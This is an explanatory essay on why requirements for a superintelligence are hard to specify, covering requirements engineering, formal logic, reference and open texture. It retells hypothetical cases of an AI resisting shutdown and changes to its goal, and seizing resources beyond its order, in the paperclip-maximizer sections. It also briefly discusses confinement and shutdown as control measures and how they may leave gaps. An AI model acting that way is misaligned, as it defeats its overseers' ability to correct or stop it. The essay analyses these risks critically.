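# Why it is hard to specify requirements for a superintelligence

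## What does it mean to specify requirements for a superintelligence?

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering for working out what a system must do and writing it down. Its practitioners question the people who will use, pay for or live with the system, document the answers, and check the documents for ambiguities and gaps. The field grew up around systems such as lifts, telephone exchanges and aircraft controls. It exists because software can meet its specification exactly and still cause a disaster if the specification is wrong.

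A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among these tasks. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good only at chess. No superintelligence had been built when Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), two researchers at TU Wien in Vienna, proposed in *Superintelligence Safety* to treat its safety as a problem for requirements engineers. They started from two familiar stories.

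In Greek myth, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could no longer eat. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, somebody orders a superintelligence to "Make paperclips". The system raises money by predicting the stock market and builds factories. People soon become an obstacle because they might try to halt production or switch the system off, but they are unable to stop it. Eventually, the whole observable universe consists of paperclips. Kaindl and Ferdigg interpret both the wish and the order as requirements that were not specified precisely enough. To their knowledge, nobody writing about AI safety had described them this way before.

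Kaindl and Ferdigg assume, though they call this usually unrealistic, that the people in charge already know what they require and need only write it down and pass it on. Even here, they find a confusion in the profession's own standards. A 2017 international vocabulary for software engineers defines a requirement both as a statement that expresses a need and as a condition that a product must meet. Kaindl and Ferdigg insist on separating the two because a person can hand over only the statement. The intent is what the responsible people want, whether or not anyone has written it down, and problems arise when the statement differs from it.

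Ambiguity is the most familiar source of such a difference. "Can you produce paperclips?" may be a question or a request. "Make paperclips" leaves open how many to make, by when and at what cost. The natural way to avoid ambiguity is to write in a formal logic, a language of symbols with fixed rules for combining them. These symbols include predicates, such as Paperclip(x), which are true or false of each object. Readers then cannot disagree about how the parts of a sentence fit together.

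Even when a specification has a predicate for paperclips, people can disagree about which objects it covers. Somebody has to connect the predicate to things in the world, which Kaindl and Ferdigg call grounding. They expect grounding to leave loopholes, which are behaviours that satisfy the specification as written but defeat its purpose. The last obstacle is incompleteness, where the specification omits something that the intent demands. They write that requirements engineering currently has no general solution for incompleteness.

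The 2019 paper gives each obstacle only a few sentences. The workshop version, *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2020), largely repeats them and singles out ambiguity and incompleteness as the major concerns. Kaindl and Ferdigg offer no proof or experiment. They appeal to the common wisdom of their field, and their conclusion is suitably tentative, that a perfect specification "may not be possible". Their opening example, Midas's wish, is a poor fit for the word "imprecise", because the wish had one plain meaning and he received exactly what he had asked for. Wording the same wish more precisely would not have helped, because it didn't account for his need to eat.

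### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

A distinction from the 1990s makes it easier to see where each obstacle enters. Pamela Zave, who worked on formal methods for requirements with the software theorist Michael Jackson, recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as control. Jackson's answer begins by dividing the world in two. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls the programmed computer the machine, and the part of the world in which people will install it and judge its effects the environment. He then separates three kinds of statement:

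- A requirement (R) is a condition that people want to hold in the world once the system is running.
- A domain assumption (E) is a statement about the world that they take to be true whatever the system does.
- A specification (S) is a written condition on the system's own behaviour, meant to bring the requirement about.

A customer who orders a lift wants the car to come to the right floor and stop there, which is a requirement about the car, not about the computer that controls it. The computer can only switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and register whether a sensor in the shaft is on. Everything else depends on facts about lifts, and Jackson lists four. If the motor runs in the upward direction, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The car can move only vertically, from one floor to the next. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches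 below that floor and 0.25 inch above it. When the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches before it halts.

With these assumptions in hand the specification is easy to write: set the motor to "up", switch it on, and switch it off when the sensor at the wanted floor comes on. The arithmetic shows why this works. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, the car coasts for 8 inches, and it halts a quarter of an inch short. Even if the computer reacts so late that the car covers an extra half inch, it stops only a quarter of an inch too high. Jackson writes the general relation as

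E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ stands for entailment, which means that the requirement R must follow from the domain assumptions E and the specification S together. Other authors use different letters for the domain assumptions (Kaindl and Ferdigg write K). Jackson distinguishes entailment from the weaker claim that *if* E and S are true, then R happens to be true as well. That claim would be another assertion about the world, and somebody would have to check it. With entailment, only E and S need checking, because R follows from them without further knowledge of the environment. Any fact about the environment that the deduction needs must therefore appear in E.

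The formula also locates a kind of failure that inspecting the software would not reveal. Suppose the brakes wear and the car now coasts for 10 inches. The computer still satisfies S, but the car stops an inch and three quarters above the floor because the statement in E about how far the car coasts is now false.

Jackson adds that E must describe the environment as it will be after the machine starts work, which is hard to predict when the machine itself changes people's habits or the flow of traffic. This problem is much more serious for a superintelligence than for a lift, because a superintelligence has so much power over its surroundings that few statements about them are true whatever it does.

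In the paperclip example, R is a good supply of paperclips, with the rest of the world left much as it was, and S is the order to "produce as many paperclips as possible". In an ordinary factory with an ordinary machine, S brings about something close to R because of unwritten assumptions: the machine cannot buy steel, cannot leave the building, and stops when a foreman cuts the power. In Bostrom's story, S is the same but all of these assumptions are false, so S can fail to bring about R even if it is worded as well as a factory manager would word it.

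### Four ways to fail

Kaindl and Ferdigg's three obstacles, together with a fourth that they mention in passing, correspond to different faults in this scheme.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the lift | In the paperclip order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The text has more than one reading | "Stop at the floor" could mean the next floor or the one that the passenger chose | "Make paperclips" could mean a boxful or as many as possible |
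| Wrong grounding | A predicate picks out the wrong things in the world | An engineer takes "sensor on" to mean "car at the floor", and the doors open eight inches too low | The system counts clip-shaped specks of metal that could never hold paper |
| Omission | The text lacks something that the intent demands | Nothing in S keeps the doors shut while the car moves | Nothing in S protects the people whose resources the system takes |
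| No pursuit of the specification | The system's behaviour does not satisfy S | A programming error leaves the motor running | The system has some other goal altogether |

These problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. A formal logic removes ambiguity but does little about the others. For wrong grounding, Jackson recommends supplementing the formal text with designations, which are informal rules for recognising when a basic predicate applies. Avoiding omissions requires knowing what people want and how the world works, which notation doesn't provide. These remedies only improve the document, and a system may still not do what a flawless document prescribes. Jackson's formula doesn't cover this danger, because it derives R from the assumption that the machine satisfies S. In ordinary software the danger is a programming error, and Jackson cites the Therac-25, a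 radiotherapy machine, as an example.

Kaindl and Ferdigg write that perfect requirements would not help if a superintelligence were malevolent and did not necessarily satisfy them. The history of their own example suggests that this problem can arise without malice.

Bostrom's 2003 paper mentions paperclips twice, but nobody asks for them in either case. He first uses them as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, to make the point that an artificial mind need not share human motives. Such a system would resist any attempt to change its goal. Later he imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a system's goals, and the resulting superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The request for paperclips first appears in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI that manages production in a factory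 is given the final goal of making as many as possible. Kaindl and Ferdigg retell this version.

The book also considers whether a more modest order would be safer. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. This order specifies the quantity but not when to stop checking it. Once the agent seems to have ten, it still gains more by becoming more certain of the count than by stopping, so it keeps consuming resources.

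Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the factory version. In the podcast *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2018, he said that as far as he knew the example was his own, though it could be Bostrom's. He had feared a "randomly rolled utility function". A utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome, and the system tries to maximize that value. In his version, the highest value happens to fall on a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip, a goal nobody chose. People later retold this as a story about a factory, which he thinks is misleading because the people who build such systems would not be foolish enough to order paperclips. In his view, the hard part is getting a system to have any particular goal and keep it.

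The AI Alignment Forum's reference entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* makes the same correction in the field's terms. Yudkowsky meant the example to show a failure of inner alignment, in which training leaves the AI with a different goal from the one people gave it. Many readers thought it showed a failure of outer alignment, in which people give the AI the wrong goal.

If Yudkowsky is right, requirements engineers are working on the smaller part of the problem. His example is the task of putting two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. The task raises no deep moral question, yet he thinks getting a system to do that much accounts for 90 per cent of the difficulty of alignment, if not 99. One danger he lists is that the system builds fortresses around the strawberries to make success more certain. A system that faithfully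 pursued a specification with a gap in it could do the same, so the problem of specifying a goal overlaps with the problem of getting a system to pursue it. A builder who had solved the second problem would still have to choose the goal and write it down.

### Before or after the system exists

Kaindl and Ferdigg distinguish two occasions for specifying requirements. People might specify requirements for particular problems to a superintelligence that already exists, as when they order it to make paperclips, or they might do requirements engineering while they build the system. Kaindl and Ferdigg conclude that the first may never succeed perfectly, so they focus on the second. They want it to start early, on systems that are not yet superintelligent, because the change to superintelligence could come suddenly.

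Kaindl and Ferdigg start from Bostrom's book, which sorts the methods of control into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by confining it so that it affects the outside world only through one approved channel, or by shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Kaindl and Ferdigg think engineers could write most of these limits as ordinary constraints using existing theory. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants, for instance by giving it rules or limiting its ambitions. They find existing theory insufficient for this second class because a superintelligence may form new goals while it runs, and they propose extending the theory to cover such changes.

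Kaindl and Ferdigg also expect existing safety practice to fall short. ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, deals with functions that fail. A superintelligence could create a hazard even when all its functions work, so they call for a new kind of safety requirement to cover that case. To find out what people want, they were preparing web questionnaires for respondents of different ages, trades and levels of education. They planned to draft requirements from the answers, ask the respondents to criticize them, and then write a second draft.

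Their confidence about capability control is the most doubtful part of the plan. "Affect the outside world only through the approved channel" is itself a specification, and someone has to ground it by deciding which physical events count as effects on the outside world. A computer warms the room it stands in, for example, and its builders must decide whether that counts. They must also think of every other route by which the system could act, and they may miss some. Work during construction does let people shape what the system will pursue, which a later order cannot do, but the constraints they set can still be ambiguous, grounded wrongly or incomplete.

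## What does a formal logic settle, and what does it leave open?

Kaindl and Ferdigg expect a formal logic to remove ambiguity but not to solve the problem of grounding its predicates. Logicians can state both claims precisely because they separate the rules for building sentences from the assignment of meanings to symbols.

The syntax of a logic is the set of rules that determine which strings of symbols are sentences and how their parts group together. In first-order logic, the standard kind, sentences are built from predicates such as Paperclip(x), names for single objects, connectives such as "not", "and" and "if", and the quantifiers ∀x ("for every object x") and ∃x ("there is an object x such that"). The logic is called first-order because its variables range only over objects, not over properties or sets of objects. The syntax does not specify what "Paperclip" refers to, so an engineer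 could replace the word everywhere with "Cherry" and every proof would still be valid.

An interpretation specifies what the symbols refer to. Its domain is the collection of objects that the variables range over. It assigns an object to each name, a set of objects, called the extension, to each predicate, and a set of ordered pairs to each relation such as "x is in y". These assignments determine which sentences are true. Paperclip(a) is true if the object named a belongs to the extension of Paperclip, "not A" is true if A is false, and ∃x Paperclip(x) is true if at least one object in the domain belongs to that extension. Logicians call an interpretation a model of a list of sentences if it makes all of them true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to AI models.

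### What formality buys

The English sentence "Some switch stops every machine" has two readings. There may be one master switch for the whole factory, or each machine may have a switch of its own. In first-order logic the two readings are different sentences:

- ∃s (Switch(s) ∧ ∀m (Machine(m) → Stops(s, m)))
- ∀m (Machine(m) → ∃s (Switch(s) ∧ Stops(s, m)))

In a formal logic, the writer has to choose one sentence. This helps with a safety requirement, because a factory that satisfies the weaker sentence may have no master switch.

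A formal logic also defines exactly what follows from a list of axioms, the sentences that the writer takes as given. A conclusion follows if it is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true. Nobody could inspect all of these interpretations one by one, but a proof makes that unnecessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* explains, Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that fixed rules of inference are enough to derive every sentence of first-order logic that is true under all interpretations. A computer can check such a derivation line by line by comparing the shapes of the symbols. It needs no information about paperclips or switches, so a correct proof holds under unintended interpretations as well as the intended one.

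### Two interpretations of the same axioms

Suppose an engineer describes a small store of paperclips in four axioms:

1. ∀x (Paperclip(x) → ∃y (Wire(y) ∧ CutFrom(x, y))). Every paperclip comes from a coil of wire.
2. ∀x (Paperclip(x) → ∃y (Box(y) ∧ In(x, y))). Every paperclip is in a box.
3. ∀x ¬(Paperclip(x) ∧ Box(x)). Nothing is both a paperclip and a box.
4. ∃x Paperclip(x). There is at least one paperclip.

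An empty store would satisfy every axiom except the last. Adding that one lets the engineer prove that at least two things exist, because there is a paperclip, it is in a box, and the box is not the paperclip.

Here are two interpretations, one about objects on a shelf and one about records in the computer that keeps track of them.

| Symbol | On the shelf | In the stock database |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Two steel paperclips, a coil of wire, a cardboard box | Records 101, 102, 201 and 301 |
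| Paperclip(x) | The two paperclips | Records 101 and 102 |
| Wire(x) | The coil | Record 201 |
| Box(x) | The cardboard box | Record 301 |
| CutFrom(x, y) | Somebody cut x from y | The "material" field of x contains the number of y |
| In(x, y) | x is inside y | The "location" field of x contains the number of y |

Records 101 and 102 both have 201 in the material field and 301 in the location field, so all four axioms are true of the database. The proof that at least two things exist also applies to the database, where it shows that there are at least two records. The axioms would still be true of the database if someone emptied the shelf.

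If the engineer now orders a system to create as many objects as possible for which Paperclip(x) is true, the system must cut and bend wire under one interpretation and insert records under the other. A system that inserted records would have made a misreading, which means giving a specification an interpretation that its authors did not intend, but it would not have broken any rule of the logic.

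The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an even smaller example, a theory of three sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. All three sentences remain true if "Bolt" names the number 3, "Powell" names 5, "Gatlin" names 4, and "is Jamaican" applies to the odd numbers.

The engineer's obvious response is to add axioms, such as one stating that every paperclip weighs about a gram. If the records have a weight field, the database satisfies this axiom too, with "weighs" referring to the entry in that field. An axiom with no matching field would exclude this particular database, so she might hope to keep adding axioms until only real paperclips satisfy them all.

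### Why more axioms cannot single out the objects

A short proof shows that she cannot succeed. Let M be any interpretation that makes all her axioms true, such as the one about the shelf. Pair the objects in M's domain one-to-one with the objects in another collection, or with the same objects in a different order. Let h(a) be the partner of a.

Now build a second interpretation, M\*, by moving every label from an object to its partner. A name for a in M becomes a name for h(a) in M\*. A predicate is true of h(a) in M\* exactly when it is true of a in M. A relation holds between h(a) and h(b) in M\* exactly when it holds between a and b in M. Every sentence then has the same truth value in both interpretations:

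- **Simple sentences.** Paperclip(a) is true in M\* exactly when it is true in M, because M\* moves the name and the predicate together.
- **Connectives.** The truth of "not A" or "A and B" depends only on the truth of A and B. If these keep their truth values, so does the whole.
- **Quantifiers.** Suppose "there is an x such that ..." is true in M because some object d fits the description. Then h(d) fits it in M\*. The reverse also holds, because every object in the domain of M\* is the partner of some object in M. "For every x" adds nothing new, since it means that there is no x for which the description fails.

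Every sentence is built in finitely many of these steps, so no sentence changes its truth value. This includes any axiom the engineer might add later, if it is true in M.

We can reinterpret every predicate by swapping the roles of one paperclip and the cardboard box on the shelf, leaving the other objects' roles unchanged. "Paperclip" is then true of the box and the other paperclip, "Box" is true of a paperclip, and all four axioms are still true. Other rearrangements make "Paperclip" true of any two of the four objects, so it has six possible extensions, five of which are wrong. Adding a complete physics of steel would not exclude the wrong ones, because each rearrangement also applies to the extensions of "steel", "bends" and "weighs".

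Axioms can require exactly two paperclips, or forbid anything to be in two boxes at once, and so exclude every interpretation with a different pattern of objects and relations. They cannot distinguish two interpretations with the same pattern. This is still true in a more powerful logic, with variables that range over sets of objects, because matching the objects of one interpretation with those of the other also matches their sets.

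### The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem

Relabelling objects does not change how many there are, but the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem shows that first-order axioms cannot fix even that number if the domain is infinite. The theorem relies on Georg Cantor's discovery that infinite collections come in different sizes. A collection is countable if its members can be paired off with whole numbers, and Cantor proved that there are too many real numbers (the points on a line) for this.

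By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a countable list of first-order sentences with an infinite model also has a model whose domain is countable. In the upward version of the theorem, such a list has models of every infinite size. The theorem leads to Skolem's paradox, which the logician Thoralf Skolem discussed in 1922. The usual axioms for sets imply that uncountable sets exist, yet if these axioms have a model, they have a countable one. The two facts are compatible because "uncountable", inside such a model, means only that the model contains no pairing of the set's members with the whole numbers, and a pairing can still exist outside the model.

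Any consistent first-order theory of an infinite world, including its times, places and distances, is therefore true under some interpretation in which every object is a whole number. The philosopher Peter Suber calls this multiplicity of interpretations "incurable ambiguity" in *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem*. Kaindl and Ferdigg's claim that formal logic removes ambiguity is thus true of grammar, but not of what the symbols stand for.

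An engineer specifying paperclips does not need the theorem. A warehouse is finite, and relabelling already defeats any attempt to fix the meaning of "Paperclip" with axioms. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) about the philosophical argument that follows. That argument requires only that a relabelled copy of a model satisfies the same sentences, which he called "pretty trivial". The theorem adds only a minor point about infinite sizes.

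### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used these results against what he called metaphysical realism. On this view, the world is as it is whatever anyone believes, so even a theory that passes every possible test might be false. Putnam supposes that scientists have such a theory. It is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it has a model. He then replaces the observable objects in the model with their real counterparts, so that words such as "red" and "touches" apply correctly to everything people can observe. This interpretation makes the whole theory true and agrees with every observation. If an interpretation needs nothing more to count as the intended one, the realist can no longer explain how the theory might be false.

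In this version, only words for unobservable things such as electrons are open to reinterpretation. But if the only data are sensations, Putnam adds, then what "cat" and "dog" apply to can also vary between acceptable interpretations. He sees the same difficulty for psychologists who think of the brain as a computer with an internal language. If the computer's program refers only to what is inside the computer, it is unclear how the predicates of that language come to apply to things outside it.

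His book *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives the relabelling version. Putnam defines a "cat\*" and a "mat\*" by cases:

| Situation | A cat\* is | A mat\* is | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat, and some cherry is on a tree | a cherry | a tree | true |
| Some cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | a cat | a mat | true |
| No cat is on a mat | a cherry | a quark | false |

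The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) points out that somebody could take "cat" to mean cat\* and "mat" to mean mat\* without changing the truth value of "A cat is on a mat" in any possible situation. Putnam had thus strengthened the argument to cover what would be true in other circumstances as well as what is actually true. An engineer who tested only whether whole sentences were true could run every conceivable test without finding the difference between the two interpretations.

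Tim Button, who edits PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, notes that Putnam meant radical indeterminacy as a threat to the realist and did not accept it himself. Putnam did not believe, for example, that "cat" might mean cherries. He concluded that people who know how to use a language do not then need to find an interpretation for it: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

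### Causal contact and "just more theory"

Many philosophers would reply that causes fix reference. Cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat", either directly or through other speakers. Putnam had helped to develop such causal theories, but he denied that they solve this problem. He wrote that adding a causal theory of reference to the rest of science "is just adding more theory". The word "causes" is itself a symbol, so relabelling changes its extension along with those of the other symbols. The engineer could add an axiom that paperclips cause the system's reports of paperclips. The axiom would also be true in the database if "causes" stood for a link between a stock record and a report.

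Lewis replied that this confuses a constraint with a description of the constraint. A causal theorist requires "Paperclip" to stand in the actual causal relation to its extension, whatever anyone has written about that relation. An interpretation that only makes the sentences about causation true is not enough. Suppose the engineer adds the axiom "every paperclip is a physical object". The database still satisfies the axioms if "physical object" stands for records of a certain type. If she instead examines the proposed interpretations and rejects any whose domain consists of records, the database fails. Lewis admits that a sceptic can always ask what the words "causes" and "record" refer to in her explanation, and that she cannot answer without using more words. He thinks this shows only that she cannot win the debate, and that she may still be right.

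The philosopher Michael Resnik gave Lewis's distinction a logical basis in 1987. Putnam's argument works only if every condition on a theory's models has a counterpart that the theory can express. But Alfred Tarski had proved that a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, so such a theory cannot express the condition that a model makes all its sentences true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers seem to think Lewis and Resnik are right, although Button and others have defended Putnam with more elaborate arguments, and whether these succeed is still an open question. Putnam eventually gave up the argument. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes his admission in 2015 that a theory could be ideal as far as anyone can tell and still be false. He was withdrawing a conclusion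 about truth, which does not affect the mathematics of relabelling.

Lewis's own constraint concerns the things that words might refer to, rather than causation. He adapted it from a proposal by the philosopher G. H. Merrill. Most collections of objects are miscellaneous, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis considers these natural collections more eligible as meanings. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Others are more natural the shorter the chains of definition that connect them to these, so cats, pencils and puddles are moderately natural and a random assortment is hardly natural at all. The correct interpretation best balances choosing natural meanings against making people's beliefs true.

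This rules out the shuffled shelf, since a cardboard box together with one paperclip is a poor candidate for the meaning of any word. It is less clear that it rules out the database, because records with a common format also resemble one another, and a physicist would need a long chain of definitions to reach either records or paperclips. Lewis concedes that rabbits may be only slightly more eligible than undetached parts of rabbits, if they are more eligible at all. Even if paperclips are more eligible than records, this helps a specification only if the system divides the world in the same way. AI researchers discuss that empirical claim under the name of natural abstractions.

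Putnam looks to the use of language to explain what fixes the interpretation of sentences, causal theorists look to causes, and Lewis looks to natural similarities. They all agree that a list of sentences doesn't fix its own interpretation, so something besides the text has to do it. An engineer is concerned with this shared point, so the dispute matters less to her than to a philosopher.

### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

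In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) defines a symbol system as a set of physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, combined by explicit rules according to their shape alone. People can read the whole system as being about something, but the meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad asks how that meaning could belong to the system itself.

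He compares the task to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as code-breakers sometimes do, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Someone with no first language would only ever move from one meaningless string to another. Access to all of Chinese literature would not help them, just as extra axioms do not help the engineer. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that computers face the same problem even with representations in first-order logic.

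Harnad proposed to solve the problem by grounding a basic stock of symbols in two kinds of non-symbolic representation. Iconic representations are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the retina, and they let a system tell two inputs apart. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, so the system can identify a horse. A neural network could learn these features from examples with feedback. Further symbols would then be grounded through definitions that use the basic ones. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after learning that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

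His test is behavioural. If a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, then its interactions with those things fix what the symbols mean. He also remarks that grounding is strictly a problem for people who want to model the mind, since engineers who get all the performance they want from a machine have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to the machine itself. A specification for a superintelligence needs grounding in a more modest sense. The system's behaviour must depend on real paperclips in the way the specification's writers intend, whether or not the system understands the word.

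### What the construction of a system fixes

Putnam starts with a finished language and asks which of its many interpretations is correct. A working machine doesn't have to make that choice, because its sensors, programs and motors already determine when it applies a symbol and what it does as a result.

A simple example is SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968. It obeyed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the programming made "block" correspond to particular virtual objects. Logic alone would allow "block" to mean cherries, but nothing in SHRDLU's operation connected the word to cherries. Its symbols had a definite use, although they were connected to entries in a computer's memory, like the records in the stock database.

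A factory machine could narrow the meaning of "Paperclip" further than axioms can. Suppose its count of paperclips rises by one whenever something breaks a beam of light across a conveyor belt. The beam is an actual causal connection, not an axiom about one, so the "just more theory" objection does not apply. But the machine also counts a moth that flies through the beam. The way the machine is built fixes one of the uses of "Paperclip" that the axioms allow, but not quite the one the engineer intended.

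Programmers do not themselves write the connection between a language model's internal states and the world. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, even if the information arrives indirectly through human writing. Training must also have preserved the state because carrying this information helped the model succeed. They argue that models trained to give accurate answers can meet both conditions, but warn that the resulting categories may differ from human ones. Cojocariu (2026) holds in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem remains unsolved.

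The proof about relabelling shows that axioms alone do not ground a predicate, but it leaves open whether sensors or training can. Once some predicates are grounded, sentences can help ground others. Lewis gives the example of a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The detective's other words already refer to things, so the description gives the new name a referent if somebody fits it. Similarly, an engineer whose system can already recognize wire, bends and sheets of paper could try to define "Paperclip" in terms of them.

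## Why can no definition settle what counts as a paperclip?

An engineer who tries to define "Paperclip" in terms of wire, bends and sheets of paper is following standard advice in requirements engineering. Jackson calls the basic terms of a description its ground terms. Three ground terms, "male", "female" and "parent", are enough to define family relationships such as "aunt", "niece" and "second cousin", so anyone who understands the three ground terms can understand the rest.

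Jackson thinks ground terms are difficult only when they describe the world outside the machine. Nobody doubts whether a key on a keyboard was pressed, because engineers designed the circuitry to register each key as either pressed or not. But people may well disagree about whether one car hit another in a traffic incident. A specification describes events like key presses, which happen where the machine meets its environment, so engineers can reasonably expect it to be formal. A requirement about paperclips describes the world outside the machine, which nobody has designed so that every object either clearly is or clearly isn't a paperclip.

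### Designations and definitions

Each ground term needs a designation. Jackson writes the formal term on the left and an informal recognition rule on the right:

Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y

He chose the word "genetic" carefully, because "the mother of y" would leave readers unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "the natural mother of y" about surrogates. He adds that even "genetic mother" might fail in some "nightmare future" where a child inherits genes from more than one mother. Doctors have since done this on a small scale through mitochondrial donation, which combines genetic material from two women's eggs so that the child carries DNA from both.

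Some everyday nouns make poor ground terms. An engineer describing an airline might start with "flight", but Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, whether one flight can have two legs on different planes, and whether two planes can fly a busy shuttle flight at the same time. He therefore designates only planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognize reliably. From these he defines a "trip" as a take-off and the same plane's next landing. The definition is an abbreviation that makes the description easier to write but adds no new connection to the world.

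The difference between defining and designating matters when a system has to count things. In another of Jackson's examples, an engineer designates the movements of widgets into and out of a warehouse, then defines the expected stock as the sum of all movements so far. The actual stock, which someone could count, needs its own designation. The claim that the two numbers agree is about the world, and theft would make it false. If an engineer defined the stock of paperclips as the sum of recorded deliveries, she could not state in her specification that some had gone missing.

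Jackson's rule is that every term in every description must be either designated or defined. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of notes for software students, teaches the same two methods. No definition may lead back to itself, so each chain of definitions ends in designated terms, which refer to things people can observe. Jackson compares these terms to a narrow bridge between the description and the world. He uses as few of them as possible because a proof that a system will meet its requirements can be no more accurate than the match between these terms and the world.

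Without designations, readers have to guess what the terms mean from the sentences that contain them. When a sentence looks false, they tend to change their guess instead of questioning the sentence. The relabelling proof reinterprets terms in the same way, though readers do it unintentionally.

### The indicator at Three Mile Island

Jackson's example of a missing designation comes from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened when the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, as it was supposed to, and then failed to close. The control panel indicated that it was shut. Jackson writes the requirement for the indicator as

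IndicateValveShut(v, t) ⇔ ValveShut(v, t)

A valve's indicator should show "shut" if and only if the valve is shut. The actual indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not to the valve's position. The operators trusted it, and the reactor lost coolant for more than two hours.

Jackson argues that the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written a clear designation for ValveShut. This is plausible, but he does not show how the designers came to make it. They may have understood the difference and thought it unimportant. The indicator was also not the only cause of the damage to the core. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and the core would have survived the stuck valve if they had not. The case is still a clear example of wrong grounding. As long as the valve worked, its position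 matched the current, so tests on a working valve would not have revealed the mistake.

### Good enough for how long?

Jackson concedes that recognition rules are never perfect, because the natural world is informal and people may always meet a case where they are unsure whether a rule applies. He asks only that the rule work well enough now and in whatever conditions arise while the system is in use. "b is a bird" may work well enough for software in a children's zoo, but not for a system that helps biologists study evolution.

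The zoo's software does not create new animals, so its designers can predict what it will have to classify. A superintelligence could make kinds of objects that nobody had seen when the engineers wrote their rule. An order to make as many paperclips as possible would give it a reason to do this, because it could reach a higher count by making objects that satisfy the rule but take fewer resources to make than real paperclips. Doubtful cases that would be rare in an ordinary warehouse could become the factory's main product. The rule would have to keep working on the new objects the system made for as long as it ran.

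### Four definitions of a paperclip

An engineer might define a paperclip by its shape, material or function, or by its maker's intention. Each definition wrongly includes some objects and wrongly excludes others.

| A paperclip is | Wrongly covered | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape:** a wire about three centimetres long when bent into one loop inside another | The same shape in soft solder, which bends open and grips nothing | A triangular paperclip |
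| **Material:** about a gram of springy steel wire | A hairpin | A plastic paperclip |
| **Function:** something that holds sheets of paper together and comes off without damaging them | A clothes peg | A worn-out paperclip that no longer grips |
| **Maker's intention:** something that somebody made to hold sheets of paper together | A staple | A perfect paperclip from a system that made it only to raise a count |

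A combination of the four definitions would exclude the solder, the hairpin, the peg and the staple. It would still cover a steel clip that its maker designed to hold two sheets for one second and then snap. The engineer can add a minimum time, a number of sheets and a thickness of paper, but then has to define "sheet" and "hold" as carefully as "paperclip".

She might reply that she does not need a complete definition. She could lock a good paperclip in a drawer and order exact copies, made of the same alloy and matching its dimensions to within a hundredth of a millimetre. This would exclude every plastic paperclip, but that hardly matters, because an order to make things goes wrong only if it covers objects it shouldn't.

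The reply works well for paperclips but not for prohibitions. If the specification forbids the system to harm any person, the system could still harm people whom the definition of "person" wrongly excludes, and a narrower definition would exclude more of them. Even the order for copies has a gap, because a copy has to match the original only in the respects the engineer listed. A clip with the right alloy and dimensions could have a poisonous coating.

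### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general account of such gaps in "Verifiability" (1945), which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019). Suppose somebody says there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Neither past use of the word "cat" nor further facts about the creature settle the question.

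He called this feature of words open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P is true of it.

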